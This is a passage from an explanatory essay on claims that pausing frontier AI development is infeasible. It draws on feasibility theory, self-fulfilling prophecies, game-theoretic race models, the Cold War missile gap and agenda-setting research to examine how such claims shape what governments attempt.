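# Claims that AI restraint is infeasible and how they affect what becomes feasible

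## What it means to say that AI restraint is infeasible

AI restraint is the deliberate slowing, pausing, limiting or banning of some kind of AI development. Its best-known form is a pause, a temporary halt to work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day, known as frontier AI. A developer could pause alone or together with others. A moratorium is a more formal halt, imposed by law or agreement, that lasts until developers meet stated conditions. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote that the world should have the option of temporarily slowing or pausing frontier work.

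A common answer is that no pause can work. Three days after Anthropic's post, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). It repeated the group's earlier argument in an academic journal that a moratorium would need every government and computer firm to comply, and that some of them do not want to stop. Campaigners reply that such answers help cause the failure they predict. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that overconfidence in our own powerlessness can only "act as a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by PauseAI members da Rui and Fournes, says the conviction that nobody can stop the race is "itself a major reason no one tries".

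### Technical, strategic and political claims

An infeasibility claim is a public statement that a restriction cannot pass, cannot work or cannot last. People who make such claims about AI can mean different things.

One technical claim is that nobody could check whether the parties to a pause were complying. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on an online forum, argues that other states notice a nuclear strike within minutes, whereas a research programme aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, can look like ordinary software work or safety research until it succeeds. A reader replied that inspectors need not read anyone's code, since the parties could agree not to build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. PauseAI also relies on this hardware bottleneck, and notes that a single company, ASML, makes the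 lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The essayist answered that the danger begins at some level of capability, which a better algorithm might reach within any limit on hardware. The two sides therefore disagree about how closely capability follows computing power, an empirical question that calling a pause "impossible" tends to obscure.

A strategic claim is that rivals have no reason to comply, however good the inspectors are. The Internet Governance Project separates this from the technical problem, arguing that even with reliable detection, complying governments could not force a powerful one to keep the agreement. The forum essay gives a reason why they might all want to break it. Rivals usually cooperate because each expects the other to retaliate later if it cheats now, but if the first builder of superintelligence gains permanent control, nobody can retaliate.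 As the essayist granted, this argument assumes that the winner gains. If a hastily built system would escape its makers, the cheater would lose along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would be playing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. The essayist added that the actors most likely to cheat are those who take the danger least seriously.

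A political claim is that no government will adopt the restriction. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, called a global pause "structurally unlikely" in June 2026. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects pauses to fail politically but concedes that a government could enact one, since frontier AI depends on huge data centres and a complicated supply chain that a state could shut down. PauseAI points to surveys in which almost 70 percent of the public supports a pause. But survey support puts little pressure on politicians, as the campaigners themselves have found. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them and still asked for more public support.

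People easily switch between these claims, but different evidence would settle each one. A successful trial of chip monitoring would greatly weaken the technical claim but would not affect the political one. The Internet Governance Project makes roughly this distinction. It accepts that research on verification, the means by which parties check on each other, might help, but holds that the hard part is getting rival states to commit.

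### Feasibility and forecast

Hahn's "unlikely" and the essay's "impossible" are also different types of claim. Hahn is forecasting what will happen, whereas to call something infeasible is to say what would happen if people attempted it. Philosophers have studied this distinction at some length because critics often dismiss political ideals as unrealistic. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then offer two tests, which Hamlin (2017) sets out in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first is a yes-or-no test of whether a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules the outcome out. The second is a test of degree, which measures how probable success is if the agent tries, given soft constraints such as economic systems, institutions and culture, which lower the odds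 without making success impossible. Nothing in physics rules out a pause in AI development, so nearly all of the argument about it concerns degree.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, expresses degrees of feasibility with the formula SF(O) = P(O | maxA), where the feasibility of an outcome O is its probability given the best action open to any agent. She assumes that agents try because "we don't want to let agents off the moral hook" for things they merely will not do. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, similarly says that people can do something if they would tend to succeed were they to try and not give up. By this definition, Joe, who is so uncaring that he will never help his neighbour, is still able to help.

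This is less help to campaigners than it may look. Estlund was defending demanding standards of justice, and the same paper calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, repeats that the defence does not cover practical proposals. A pause is a practical proposal, so its advocates need a reasonable forecast as well as a reasonable feasibility. A simple product connects the two:

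P(success) = P(try) × P(success if tried)

The left-hand side is the forecast, and the last term is the feasibility. (The equation assumes that a pause happens only if someone attempts one.) Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the governments that matter make a serious attempt at a pause, and a 50 percent chance that a serious attempt succeeds. The forecast is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Now suppose that prominent people announce that a pause is impossible, and the chance of an attempt falls to 2 percent. The forecast falls to 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent, but feasibility is still 50 percent. It is now right to say that a pause almost certainly will not happen, but still wrong to say that it could not work.

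In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, David Wiens objects that many ordinary judgments of feasibility are about obstacles that stop people from trying at all. An account that defines feasibility as the probability of success given an attempt cannot capture these judgments. If a senator would lose office for proposing a pause, most people would call that a reason why a pause is infeasible, but on this account it only lowers the probability of an attempt. Whether we call such obstacles infeasibility matters less than keeping the probability of an attempt separate from the probability that it would succeed, since persuasion might quickly change the senator's prospects but would do nothing for a treaty that inspectors could not police.

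The other difficulty is deciding whose motivation counts. Lawford-Smith excludes the motivation of the agent whose action is being assessed and treats everyone else's as a soft constraint. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on Kim letting them leave. On this account, a pause might be quite feasible for Washington and Beijing together but much less so for Washington alone. Lawford-Smith even declines to call global carbon neutrality feasible, although each country could do its part, because that would ignore the problem of collective action. Defenders of the strategic claim can fairly cite this. But it also means that claims about a country's unwillingness to stop can change what is feasible, by making its rival less willing too. If Beijing hears often enough that Washington will never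 stop, and loses interest in stopping as a result, then a pause really has become less feasible for Washington.

People who say they cannot stop developing AI sometimes mean only that they will not stop unless others do. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) considers four heads of AI companies who speak of grave danger and of a race they cannot leave. Grace asks what would prevent them and the leader of China from agreeing to stop if they wanted to. One answer from readers was that the executives' power depends on investors and that they would lose it if they decided to stop. That may be true, and it is a claim about soft constraints that someone could examine.

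### How a claim can make itself true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the self-fulfilling prophecy its name. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about a flourishing bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal makes the rumour more plausible to the remaining depositors, more of them withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Unlike a prediction about the orbit of Halley's comet, a prediction about a bank can affect the outcome. Another of Merton's examples is closer to an AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the resulting stockpiles of arms help to produce the war.

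Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. In his example, Millingville's bank was solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumour that caused a run on it. Had it already been bankrupt, the rumour would have been true and the depositors would have been sensible to withdraw their money. The requirement matters because the bank fails either way, so its failure doesn't show whether the rumour was false. Merton calls the result a "reign of error", because the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. Similarly, if nobody attempts an AI pause, the lack of one can look like proof that it was infeasible, though it doesn't show how an attempt would have gone.

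*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) drops the requirement that the belief be false at the start, which can be very hard to establish. It requires instead that an actor acts on a belief, that the act makes the belief true, and that the outcome would have been different had the actor believed something else. For infeasibility claims, this definition gives four conditions.

1. The actors who matter believe the claim.
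2. They act on it, or decline to act because of it.
3. The outcome depends on what they do.
4. Without the claim, the outcome would have differed.

Each condition can fail. Bricmont's hesitation is poor evidence for the first, because a lack of pressure from voters held her back and she may have thought a pause workable. The second fails when the belief is an excuse. Biggs raises this doubt about one of Merton's own examples, asking whether white Americans who denied black schools money would have provided it if they had stopped believing in black inferiority. The same doubt applies to a company or government that calls a pause impossible but would race even if it thought one possible. The third fails when the people who hold the belief have no influence on the result.

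The fourth is the most demanding, and the invented numbers above show why. In a hundred worlds like that one, five would have had a pause if nobody had made the claim, and one has a pause despite it. The claim therefore accounts for four of the ninety-nine failures, and the other ninety-five would have happened anyway. If an attempt had been 80 percent likely and the claim had cut that to 10 percent, the forecast for a pause would have dropped from 40 percent to 5, and the claim would account for thirty-five of ninety-five failures. An infeasibility claim does most damage to a restriction that already had a real chance. PauseAI's statement that pessimism can only fulfil itself is too strong, because accurate pessimism also saves effort for measures with better odds, which is roughly what Leicht recommends.

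If a claim that AI restraint is infeasible only discourages attempts, it makes the forecast "there will be no pause" come true, but the claim that a pause could not succeed stays false and untested. To make that second claim true, belief in it has to lower the chance that an attempted pause would succeed, for instance by persuading governments not to fund the inspection methods an agreement would need. Hamlin's account of feasibility allows for this, because what is feasible depends partly on what people know at the time. Space flight was out of reach in the early twentieth century and routine by its end because of research, so people who decide that research is pointless help to keep a goal infeasible.

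A claim can also provoke the behaviour that refutes it. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote; a plainer name is a self-defeating claim. If hearing that nothing can stop AI makes people angry enough to organise, and this raises the chance of a serious attempt from 10 to 30 percent, the forecast in the example triples to 15 percent. PauseAI is in a sense counting on this reaction when it tells potential recruits that others have declared the cause hopeless. Whether a claim discourages or provokes action is an empirical question, and the same claim may have opposite effects on legislators and activists.

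### Why an expert's word carries weight

Most legislators cannot judge whether a hidden training run would show up in electricity records, just as depositors in 1932 could not audit their bank. Both groups had to rely on what others told them. Biggs finds a similar dependence in medicine, where patients' belief in a treatment can itself relieve pain, and that belief comes from their dealings with someone they take to be an expert. In one case, surgeons had impressive early success treating chest pain with a new operation. Later trials with sham surgery showed that the operation had no physical effect, and the sham relieved less pain than the enthusiastic surgeons had with the operation. The patients' confidence seems to have depended on the surgeons'.

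AI researchers have the most authority on the technical claim and less on the others. Knowing how to train a model gives no special insight into what the Chinese leadership would sign or what a parliament would pass, but listeners seldom adjust for that, and "it can't be done" can cover all of these claims at once. The heads of AI companies also help decide the outcome, so when one of them says that nobody will stop, listeners hear an insider's prediction and learn something about that company's plans. Rivals have good reason to take both seriously. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace argues that people's sense that a pause is impossible is already a major obstacle to their supporting one. Grace offers this as an observation, without survey evidence, and it bears only on whether people believe the claim and act on it.

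## How expectations about rivals decide whether anyone holds back

Many claims that AI restraint is infeasible rest on the prediction that a rival, such as China or America, will not stop, so there is no point in our stopping either. Whether such a prediction can help make itself true depends on what each side would gain by racing, and a simple game shows why.

Two governments each choose between holding back from superintelligence and racing to build it. A government receives R if both hold back, T if it races alone, S if it holds back alone and P if both race. The table gives one government's payoffs, with invented numbers.

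| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 7 | P = 3 |

Suppose the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It can expect pR + (1 − p)S from holding back and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. Assume also that P is greater than S, so racing is the better response to a rival that races.

If T is greater than R, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If T rose from 7 to 12, even a government that fully trusted its rival to hold back would race, because it would get 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where pessimism about the rival makes no difference because the government would race anyway.

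If R is greater than T, the two governments are in an assurance game, and holding back is the better choice whenever

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here P − S is what a government loses by trusting a rival that races, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 3), or 0.5. A government that puts p at 0.6 expects 6.0 from holding back and 5.4 from racing, so it holds back. If a respected figure then announces that the rival will never stop, and p falls to 0.4, holding back is worth 4.0 and racing 4.6, so the government races. The rival's intentions may not have changed, but once it sees the other side racing it will race too, and each ends up with 3 when both could have had 10.

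The claim changes the decision only if it pushes p below the threshold. A fall in p from 0.9 to 0.7 would not have changed it, and neither would a fall from 0.3 to 0.1. But if racing alone were worth 9.5, the threshold would be 3 / 3.5, or 0.86, and a government that was 90 percent sure its rival would hold back could change its mind after one discouraging speech.

More rivals make restraint more fragile. Suppose that four rivals decide independently and that a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement. If a government gives each rival a 0.9 chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.66. At 0.8 each, it is only 0.41. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 would therefore take the government below a threshold of 0.5 with four rivals, but not with one. The independence assumption is doubtful, because rivals watch each other and follow the same news.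 If their choices move together, the joint chance is higher than these figures, but a single pessimistic statement can lower trust in all of them at once.

### Why public statements outweigh private doubts

In an assurance game, p is a guess about someone who is making the same guess about you. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied how people use information in situations like this. In their model, a large group of people each want to choose an action that fits the true state of the world, and also want to stay close to what everyone else chooses. Each person has a private signal x about the state, and everybody sees a public signal y. In equilibrium each person chooses

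a = (αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r))

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other. Suppose that the two signals are equally precise. When r is 0, each gets half the weight, as it should. When r is 0.5 the public signal gets two thirds of the weight, and when r is 0.8 it gets five sixths.

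People in the model are rational to rely heavily on the public signal. A person's private signal is good evidence about the world but poor evidence about what others will do, because the others have not seen it. When the two signals are equally precise, a person's own estimate of the state puts half the weight on the public signal. Their estimate of the average person's estimate puts three quarters on it, and their estimate of what people think others think puts seven eighths on it. Morris and Shin mention that this is also why central bankers have learned to be careful in public. Markets will follow a central bank's view of share prices, though the bank may have no special insight into them.

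Something similar could happen with AI. An American official might have good private reasons, perhaps from talks with a Chinese counterpart, to think that Beijing would accept a pause. Other governments don't know about those talks, but they have all heard a famous researcher say that China will never stop. The official can reasonably expect them to act on the researcher's statement, and so may act on it too. The worse each side's private information about the other, the more weight it gives the public statement. Morris and Shin also note that people who expect others to follow the public signal have less reason to acquire better private information.

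The model fits this case imperfectly because it describes choosing a point on a scale, whereas a government in the game above has only two options. The effect also depends on a motive to match the rival, which a government lacks when T is greater than R. The effect works in both directions, so a public promise to hold back should also have more influence than the same promise made in private.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

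Everything so far has assumed that R could be greater than T. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, any number of competitors each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, which is their chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster gives everyone a payoff of zero. The 2016 paper solves the game for competitors who know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. It finds that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely because it tempts competitors to cut back on safety, so even accurate news that a rival is close behind can do harm.

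Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built on this model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) to ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest, in response to critics who say it never could be. One critic, at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a claim about S, the game's payoff from holding back alone, and it leaves open whether the United States would want to race if China also held back.

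The model has two states, and each chooses to race or pause. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer a cost C. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no chance of losing control, but it is slower. Two other variables are the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence at all.

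The result depends mostly on C. Take two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (0.1 in the paper's units). A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82 percent of the time. By the paper's formulas, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once C is above about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call the situation below the lower figure Preemption, because both states race, and the situation above the higher figure Safe Harmony, because both pause. In between is what they call Trust, the assurance game described above. There the threshold formula gives the confidence in its rival that each state needs before it will hold back:

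| Cost of catastrophe, C | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |

This suggests that an infeasibility claim could sway a moderately worried government, with C at about 3, which changes its choice if p falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A government that sees little danger races whatever it hears about its rival, and one that thinks superintelligence would probably be the end of everything holds back regardless.

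One state may have a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader then pauses and the trailing state races, because that is its only real chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among human players. Under Subversion, the claim that the rival will not stop is true, but the leader should pause anyway.

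Claims about the prize matter as well as claims about the rival. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two cut-offs for C fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint becomes easier. If uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is in effect a claim that W is 1. Believing it pushes a listener towards racing, even if their view of China stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, partly because a rival could steal the technology.

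Roussel and colleagues then argue that states are coming to see C as higher. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers signed two months later. They also cite polls in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than is commonly assumed".

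This is the weakest part of the paper. The polls measure how worried Americans are, whereas C is how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with victory. The government actions date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Trump revoked the biggest American one, the Biden order, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The paper offers little direct evidence about how the Chinese leadership sees C, although the result depends on both sides' views. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium.

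Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model. States move only once, whereas real ones could watch each other and respond. They expect that adding states would shrink the region in which a moratorium is rational. They treat each state as a single actor, though a president facing an election may care about other things. They also treat C as known, and leave for later work the case in which each side has its own belief about C and must guess the other's. That would be the most useful extension for judging infeasibility claims. Another limit is that a pausing state can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model therefore describes a successful, temporary pause but not a moratorium that drags on for years without anyone learning how to make superintelligence safe.

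### The case that racing wins regardless

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* comes to the opposite conclusion. It argues that no government can sensibly estimate p, because nobody can know how likely a rival is to cheat in secret or how likely the cheating is to succeed. It concludes that a government should therefore choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what it got and the best it could have got. Pausing leads to the most regret if a rival cheats and gains permanent control, while cheating leads to the most regret if the government is caught and faces sanctions or even a military strike. The essay values permanent control far more than avoiding punishment, so it favors cheating and calls pausing a "robustly dominated" strategy.

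A dominated strategy usually means one that does worse whatever the other players do, and worst-case regret cannot show that a strategy is dominated. In the table at the start of this section, the regret is 3 both for holding back against a racer and for racing against a rival that holds back, so minimising worst-case regret doesn't favour either choice. In general, it favours holding back when R − T is greater than P − S, or equivalently when the threshold is below 0.5. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the settings used above, that happens once C is above about 2.9. The essay's answer comes from its assumption that the winner gains. According to a note in the essay, the ranking is open to dispute if the punishment for cheating is as terrible as nuclear war.

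The essayist's point that a rival's bid for superintelligence can look like safety research is a serious argument for a low p, but not for T exceeding R. If governments chose by worst-case regret, infeasibility claims about rivals would have no effect on them, because that rule doesn't use p. If they instead choose by expected payoff and cannot estimate p themselves, they will rely more on what prominent people say about it.

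The Internet Governance Project doubts that a halt could be enforced, because the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would not trust each other enough to stop and would not want foreign inspectors looking at their best hardware and software. If one of these powers thinks each of its five rivals has an independent 0.9 chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is only 0.59. At 0.85 each, it is 0.44. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are heavily concentrated. That is probably right for now, so a first agreement might need only the United States and China.

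The project claims that nobody could force a powerful state to comply. This matters less in an assurance game, where a state prefers to hold back if others do and so needs reassurance more than force. Inspection that catches a cheat early would help by lowering T and raising S, which lowers the threshold. The project assumes that every state has a strong incentive to defect, which follows from its other views. It has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system, so it sees little danger in racing. Its disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is therefore mostly about C. But its argument doesn't need every state to share its view. If one large state thinks the danger is small, T is greater than R for that state, so reassurance won't make it hold back, and the others can't compel it.

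### Whether there is a race to lose

Grace's observation that several heads of AI companies speak of a race they cannot leave raises the question of whether the race exists in the form they describe. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people can be building AI very fast without being in a game where going fast is the best selfish move. It adds that people use the supposed race as a reason to give up on coordination because they presume the other players won't change course. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), argues that the game is a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game) because a race would raise the risks of both war and loss of control.

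Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a proposed Californian safety law would "let China take the lead on AI". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already written about the risks of race rhetoric in 2018. Writers on AI risk also cite their paper for the rewards of moving first, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does.

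Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI governance, has since argued that the strong version of the story is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-style project, and say Chinese policy aimed instead to spread AI through the economy. Transformer adds that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not moved to centralize control of the country's computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are mainly racing each other.

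Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's latest five-year plan says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The two articles are also not independent, since the one in Transformer draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Still, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

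If they are right, American claims that China will never stop have put p too low. Several of these writers also warn that the claims could cause the race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition", and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative a dangerous fiction for the same reason. The best evidence for this is an incident that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described to Transformer. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out, whose first line says the United States is racing for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

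That is one remark at one meeting, and the larger record is mixed. By 2026 Americans had been talking about an AI race with China for nine years, yet by these authors' own account China had still not joined a race to superintelligence. Either the talk affects Beijing slowly or other things matter more there, such as its shortage of advanced chips. The effect on Washington is much clearer. Axios journalists, quoted by Transformer, reported that President Biden's senior advisers calculated "every move" on AI to keep China from getting there first. Trump's officials have used the same rivalry to argue for removing regulation. So the idea of a race, which may be a fiction, has mainly changed behaviour in the United States, where people believed it.

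### The missile gap

The United States has built up its forces before in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. A month later, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force by 1959. Intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting about mass-producing missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

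Eisenhower had private evidence to the contrary. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no large missile force. But the flights were secret and covered only part of the country, so he could not use them to settle the public argument. Everyone had seen Sputnik and heard Khrushchev, which is roughly the situation Morris and Shin describe. Satellite photographs resolved the question in 1961, and that September American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had many more.

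The belief in a missile gap was false, but it is harder to show that it caused the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and Kennedy still asked Congress the next month to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. Campaign promises and pressure from the armed forces gave him other reasons to build. But McNamara said in a 1967 speech that with accurate information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was building quickly too. In 1972 it had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles, built or under construction, against America's 1,054. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, but the Soviet Union did eventually gain the lead in missile numbers that Americans had feared in 1957.

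The episode is closer to the AI race than most Cold War examples, because the mistake was about what the rival was doing. A similar mistake about AI would probably be harder to correct. Missiles sit in fixed places where a camera can count them, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted and that measures of AI capabilities are often wrong.

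## How proposals called unrealistic drop off the agenda

A claim that AI restraint is infeasible can also have an effect inside one country, before any rival has reacted to it. Governments have time for only a small share of the things they could do. Political scientists call the list of issues a government takes up its agenda, and a proposal that never gets onto it fails without a vote. If claims that AI restraint is unrealistic keep it off the agenda, they make a serious attempt less likely, and nobody has to defend the claims in a debate.

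### Getting attention and getting a hearing

In studies of the media, "agenda-setting" means influence over which issues people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 randomly chosen voters who had not firmly decided how to vote what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The emphasis the media gave each main issue in major stories correlated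 at 0.967 with the emphasis voters gave it, and the correlation for minor stories was 0.979.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that these correlations did not prove that the media set the agenda. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, though the two researchers thought this unlikely because few voters had any other way to follow the campaign. Their tables also list only five main issues, which is very few points for a correlation, and the results for single outlets varied a lot. For major stories, the correlation was 0.96 for the New York Times and 0.30 for both Time and Newsweek. McCombs later reported that the great majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.5 or better. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, described a field still divided over which way the influence ran.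 They provided better evidence of cause than the Chapel Hill survey by showing volunteers edited newscasts over several days. The viewers generally came to rate the problems that got extra coverage as more important.

An infeasibility claim might help a proposal by publicizing it. A news story that quotes an expert saying an AI pause will never happen still informs readers that people argue about a pause. But the coverage may focus on the proposal's chances and include little about its merits. In data on the 1968 presidential race, analysis of the campaign itself, such as whether a candidate could win, made up 35 percent of the major coverage of George Wallace, a third-party candidate, compared with 30 percent for Hubert Humphrey and 25 percent for Richard Nixon. Three candidates are too few to establish a pattern, but reporters might plausibly treat long-shot policies the same way.

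The other sense of agenda-setting is the contest over which issues governments take up. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". In a 1972 book, Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished the systemic agenda, the issues that the public thinks deserve attention and that fall within the government's authority, from the institutional agenda, the issues that officials are actively considering. A pause in AI development has been on the systemic agenda at least since the open letter of 2023. Infeasibility claims probably matter more for whether a proposal moves from there to the institutional agenda.

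### Proposals that nobody makes

In the 1950s and 1960s, Robert Dahl and other political scientists measured power by looking at who got their way when a city made a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this method misses people who use power to keep a decision from arising. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting and then says nothing. The professor may have expected to find no support, or thought the proposal would die in committee. A researcher who read the minutes would find no dispute and might conclude that everyone was content with the policy.

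*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) says a non-decision occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act. A government that studies an AI pause and rejects it has made a decision, even if its reasons are bad, whereas it is a non-decision if the adviser who favoured a pause never put it in the briefing. Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of a small town, "Springdale", whose school administrators had serious complaints. Nobody had ruled against the administrators, but they kept quiet because the town's leaders were mostly not professionals, its prevailing values were rural, and it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

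The administrators were following what Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, called the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, the number of AI bills a legislature has passed or defeated is little evidence of what bills people decided not to introduce.

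A claim that a proposal is infeasible can keep it off the agenda by lowering a legislator's estimate of its chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator would gain 100 if a pause passed, but would lose 10 in favours and mockery by introducing the bill, whether or not it passed. The senator should introduce it if its chance of passing is above 10 percent. If experts have persuaded the senator that the chance is 5 percent when it is really 15, the senator will wrongly hold the bill back. If the chance really is 5 percent, holding it back is the right decision. Outside observers can't easily tell these cases apart, because the bill isn't introduced in either. Bachrach and Baratz mention in a footnote a "rule of misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly conforms to another person's supposed wishes and later learns that they misread them. The senator may never discover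 the mistake, because Congress doesn't get the chance to respond to the bill.

The calculation leaves out any benefit from a bill that fails. Hearings on such a bill may win supporters for the next one. If they do, a senator who looks only at this year's odds will give up too easily.

### How specialists decide which ideas are ready

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how an idea gets from specialists to politicians. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He described three streams that run more or less independently.

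1. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that the government should do something about. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme may draw their attention to it.
2. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, civil servants, academics and analysts at interest groups float ideas, criticise them and combine them. This goes on whether or not politicians are interested, and many specialists have a favourite solution years before there is a problem to attach it to.
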